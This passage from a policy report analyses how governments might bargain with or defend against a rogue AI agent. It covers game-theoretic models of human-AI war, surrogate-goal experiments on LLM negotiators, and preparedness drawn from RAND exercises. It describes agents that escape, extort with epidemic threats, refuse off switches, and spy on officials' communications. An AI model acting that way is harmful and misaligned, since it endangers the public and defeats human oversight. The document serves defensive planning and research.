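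This deal can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.56 from war. Together they want 1.12, and there is only 1 to divide. In general, a deal is possible only if

(A's estimate of its own chance + B's estimate of its own chance) × (1 − d) ≤ 1.

Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI systems. AI abilities are hard to measure, a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a conflict, and there are no earlier wars between the two to learn from. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently, and people who think of AI systems as obedient tools may assume they cannot lose. Both sides have a reason to bluff, and bluffing is more effective when nobody knows the truth.

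Even with perfect information, a deal can fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of winning today and a 90% chance next year, and the two sides divide something worth 1 in each year. A war today would decide who gets it in both years and destroy a fifth of its value in each. The government can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year by fighting now, or 1.44 in total. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year, even if the agent gives up everything. Next year the agent will expect 0.72 from fighting and will demand at least that much, leaving the government with at most 0.28. Waiting yields at most 1.28 in total, so the government should fight now.

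The agent could prevent this war by binding itself not to use its future strength, but it has no obvious way to do so. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect AI systems to gain power quickly. Developers keep training them with more data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI. Some possible terms of a deal would also shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken the agent, and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it. Protection from takedown would give the agent in the invented case time to grow.

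Goldstein adds that human enemies have often limited their wars by keeping to obvious limits, such as not crossing a river or not using gas. These limits usually work because both sides have something similar to protect. An AI system may have no cities or civilians, so people would have little they could agree not to attack in exchange for the safety of their own cities and civilians.

He suggests better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how quickly they grow, and property and contract rights that would let AI systems benefit from trade. He even proposes giving them a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, to give the two sides a border to respect. Most of these measures would have to be in place before a crisis. A government that granted rights to an agent threatening an epidemic would be making a concession, and other agents would learn that such threats can work.

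Goldstein is writing about AI systems with roughly human-level abilities and enough collective power to fight a war. The agent in the invented case is much weaker, and a ministry would more likely see the threat as a police matter. But the difficulty with information still applies. If the agent knows that it has a weapon but the ministry puts the chance at 0.1%, the agent may refuse any sum that the ministry would consider reasonable. A ministry that expects the agent to be much stronger next year also has a reason to act now, even if the agent's current demand is small.

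### Giving threats a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that people give to an AI agent negotiating for them, so that anyone threatening the agent can target something harmless instead. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to deal with competitors, and a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the shop unless it leaves the local market. The owner could make the agent care as much about preventing the competitor from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money, which would cost it the same and be just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the competitor burns the money, the shop loses nothing.

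Surrogate goals don't stop extortion. An agent that gives in to 40 of every 100 threats will still give in to 40, but the other 60 will end with somebody burning their own money. The competitor is no worse off than before, so it has no reason to resist the arrangement, but it also has no strong reason to prefer the harmless threat. The owner could give it one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to harmful threats, but that would backfire against a competitor who ignored the surrogate goal.

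In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can adopt such a goal. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. Each scenario came with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas. A model was supposed to give in to money-burning threats as often as to ordinary ones, without changing its usual response to ordinary threats or becoming more likely to give in to pointless ones.

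They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained the surrogate goal and asked the model to adopt it.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, taught the model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
- A three-step program had the model detect a money-burning threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and then respond to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation with no mention of surrogate goals.
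- A variant of the three-step program used a model that had received extra training in rewriting threats.

Fine-tuning matched the models' original behaviour most closely, followed closely by the three-step program. The simple prompt did much worse. The three-step program had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, for example in a bush fire. There, the three-step program changed a model's choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by more than 10 points when the model had to answer without reasoning first. It also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard ability tests, mostly because the model refused to answer more often.

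The experiments tested only the side receiving the threats. They show that a model can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one, but not that a real extortionist would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and switch to the harmless threat. The models were also old by 2026 standards, and Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. Some models at first refused every threat, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as real ones. Before testing, the researchers had to write instructions that made the models' normal behaviour more varied and sensible.

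Surrogate goals are better suited to companies that let AI agents negotiate with each other than to a ministry facing a threat to its population. The owner of an AI negotiator can change its goals and may be able to prove the change to the other side. Nobody can make millions of people care as much about an agent burning its own money as about an epidemic. The ministry could give the surrogate goal to an AI negotiator, but the threatening agent could bypass the negotiator and write to the minister or the newspapers. The agent would also have little reason to believe that the government would pay $5 million to stop it from burning money, since voters would object and officials could overrule the negotiator.

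A harmless threat would also be expensive. For it to cost the agent as much as the outbreak in the earlier example, the agent would need $20 million to lose, and an agent with that much money has less need for a ransom.

### Preparing for any response

Some preparations help whichever response the government chooses. With disease surveillance, for example, doctors can recognise an outbreak early, isolate patients and begin treatment before it spreads far. Suppose surveillance and stocks of medicine halve the loss from the outbreak in the earlier example, from $10 billion to $5 billion. At a 0.1% risk, the expected cost of refusing falls from $10 million to $5 million, and the most the ministry should pay to halve the risk falls from $5 million to $2.5 million. A takedown that provoked the agent would also do less harm. Surveillance is useful against natural diseases too, so the money isn't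 wasted even if no agent ever makes a threat.

Backups do the same for attacks on computers, as they did for Colonial Pipeline. Participants in all four of RAND's rogue-agent exercises wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. An attacker might also destroy any backups it could reach, so operators need to keep some disconnected and practise restoring services from them.

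A government also needs people who can quickly judge a threat from an AI agent. NEST is an obvious model, but the team would need AI and cybersecurity specialists, biologists and police officers, with contacts at hosting companies and AI developers. Participants in RAND's exercises noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might have to borrow them. It would still need some of its own, because a developer may be reluctant to admit that its model has escaped or is dangerous. Generous and colleagues suggest studying rogue AI on a computer with no network connection. The team could use such a computer to examine a captured copy of the agent and test how it responds to refusals and offers.

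The team would first have to find out what the agent can do and where it is running. To take the agent down, the team would already need agreements with hosting companies and foreign police forces so that they could all act at the same time. The European exercises suggest that governments should also decide in advance when an incident becomes a national crisis and who takes charge.

Officials would need a way to talk that the agent could not overhear. One group in RAND's exercises realised that a widespread rogue agent might have broken into ordinary phone and computer networks. An agent that could read the ministry's email would learn how much the ministry would pay, whether it really intended to refuse, and when the police planned to close the accounts.
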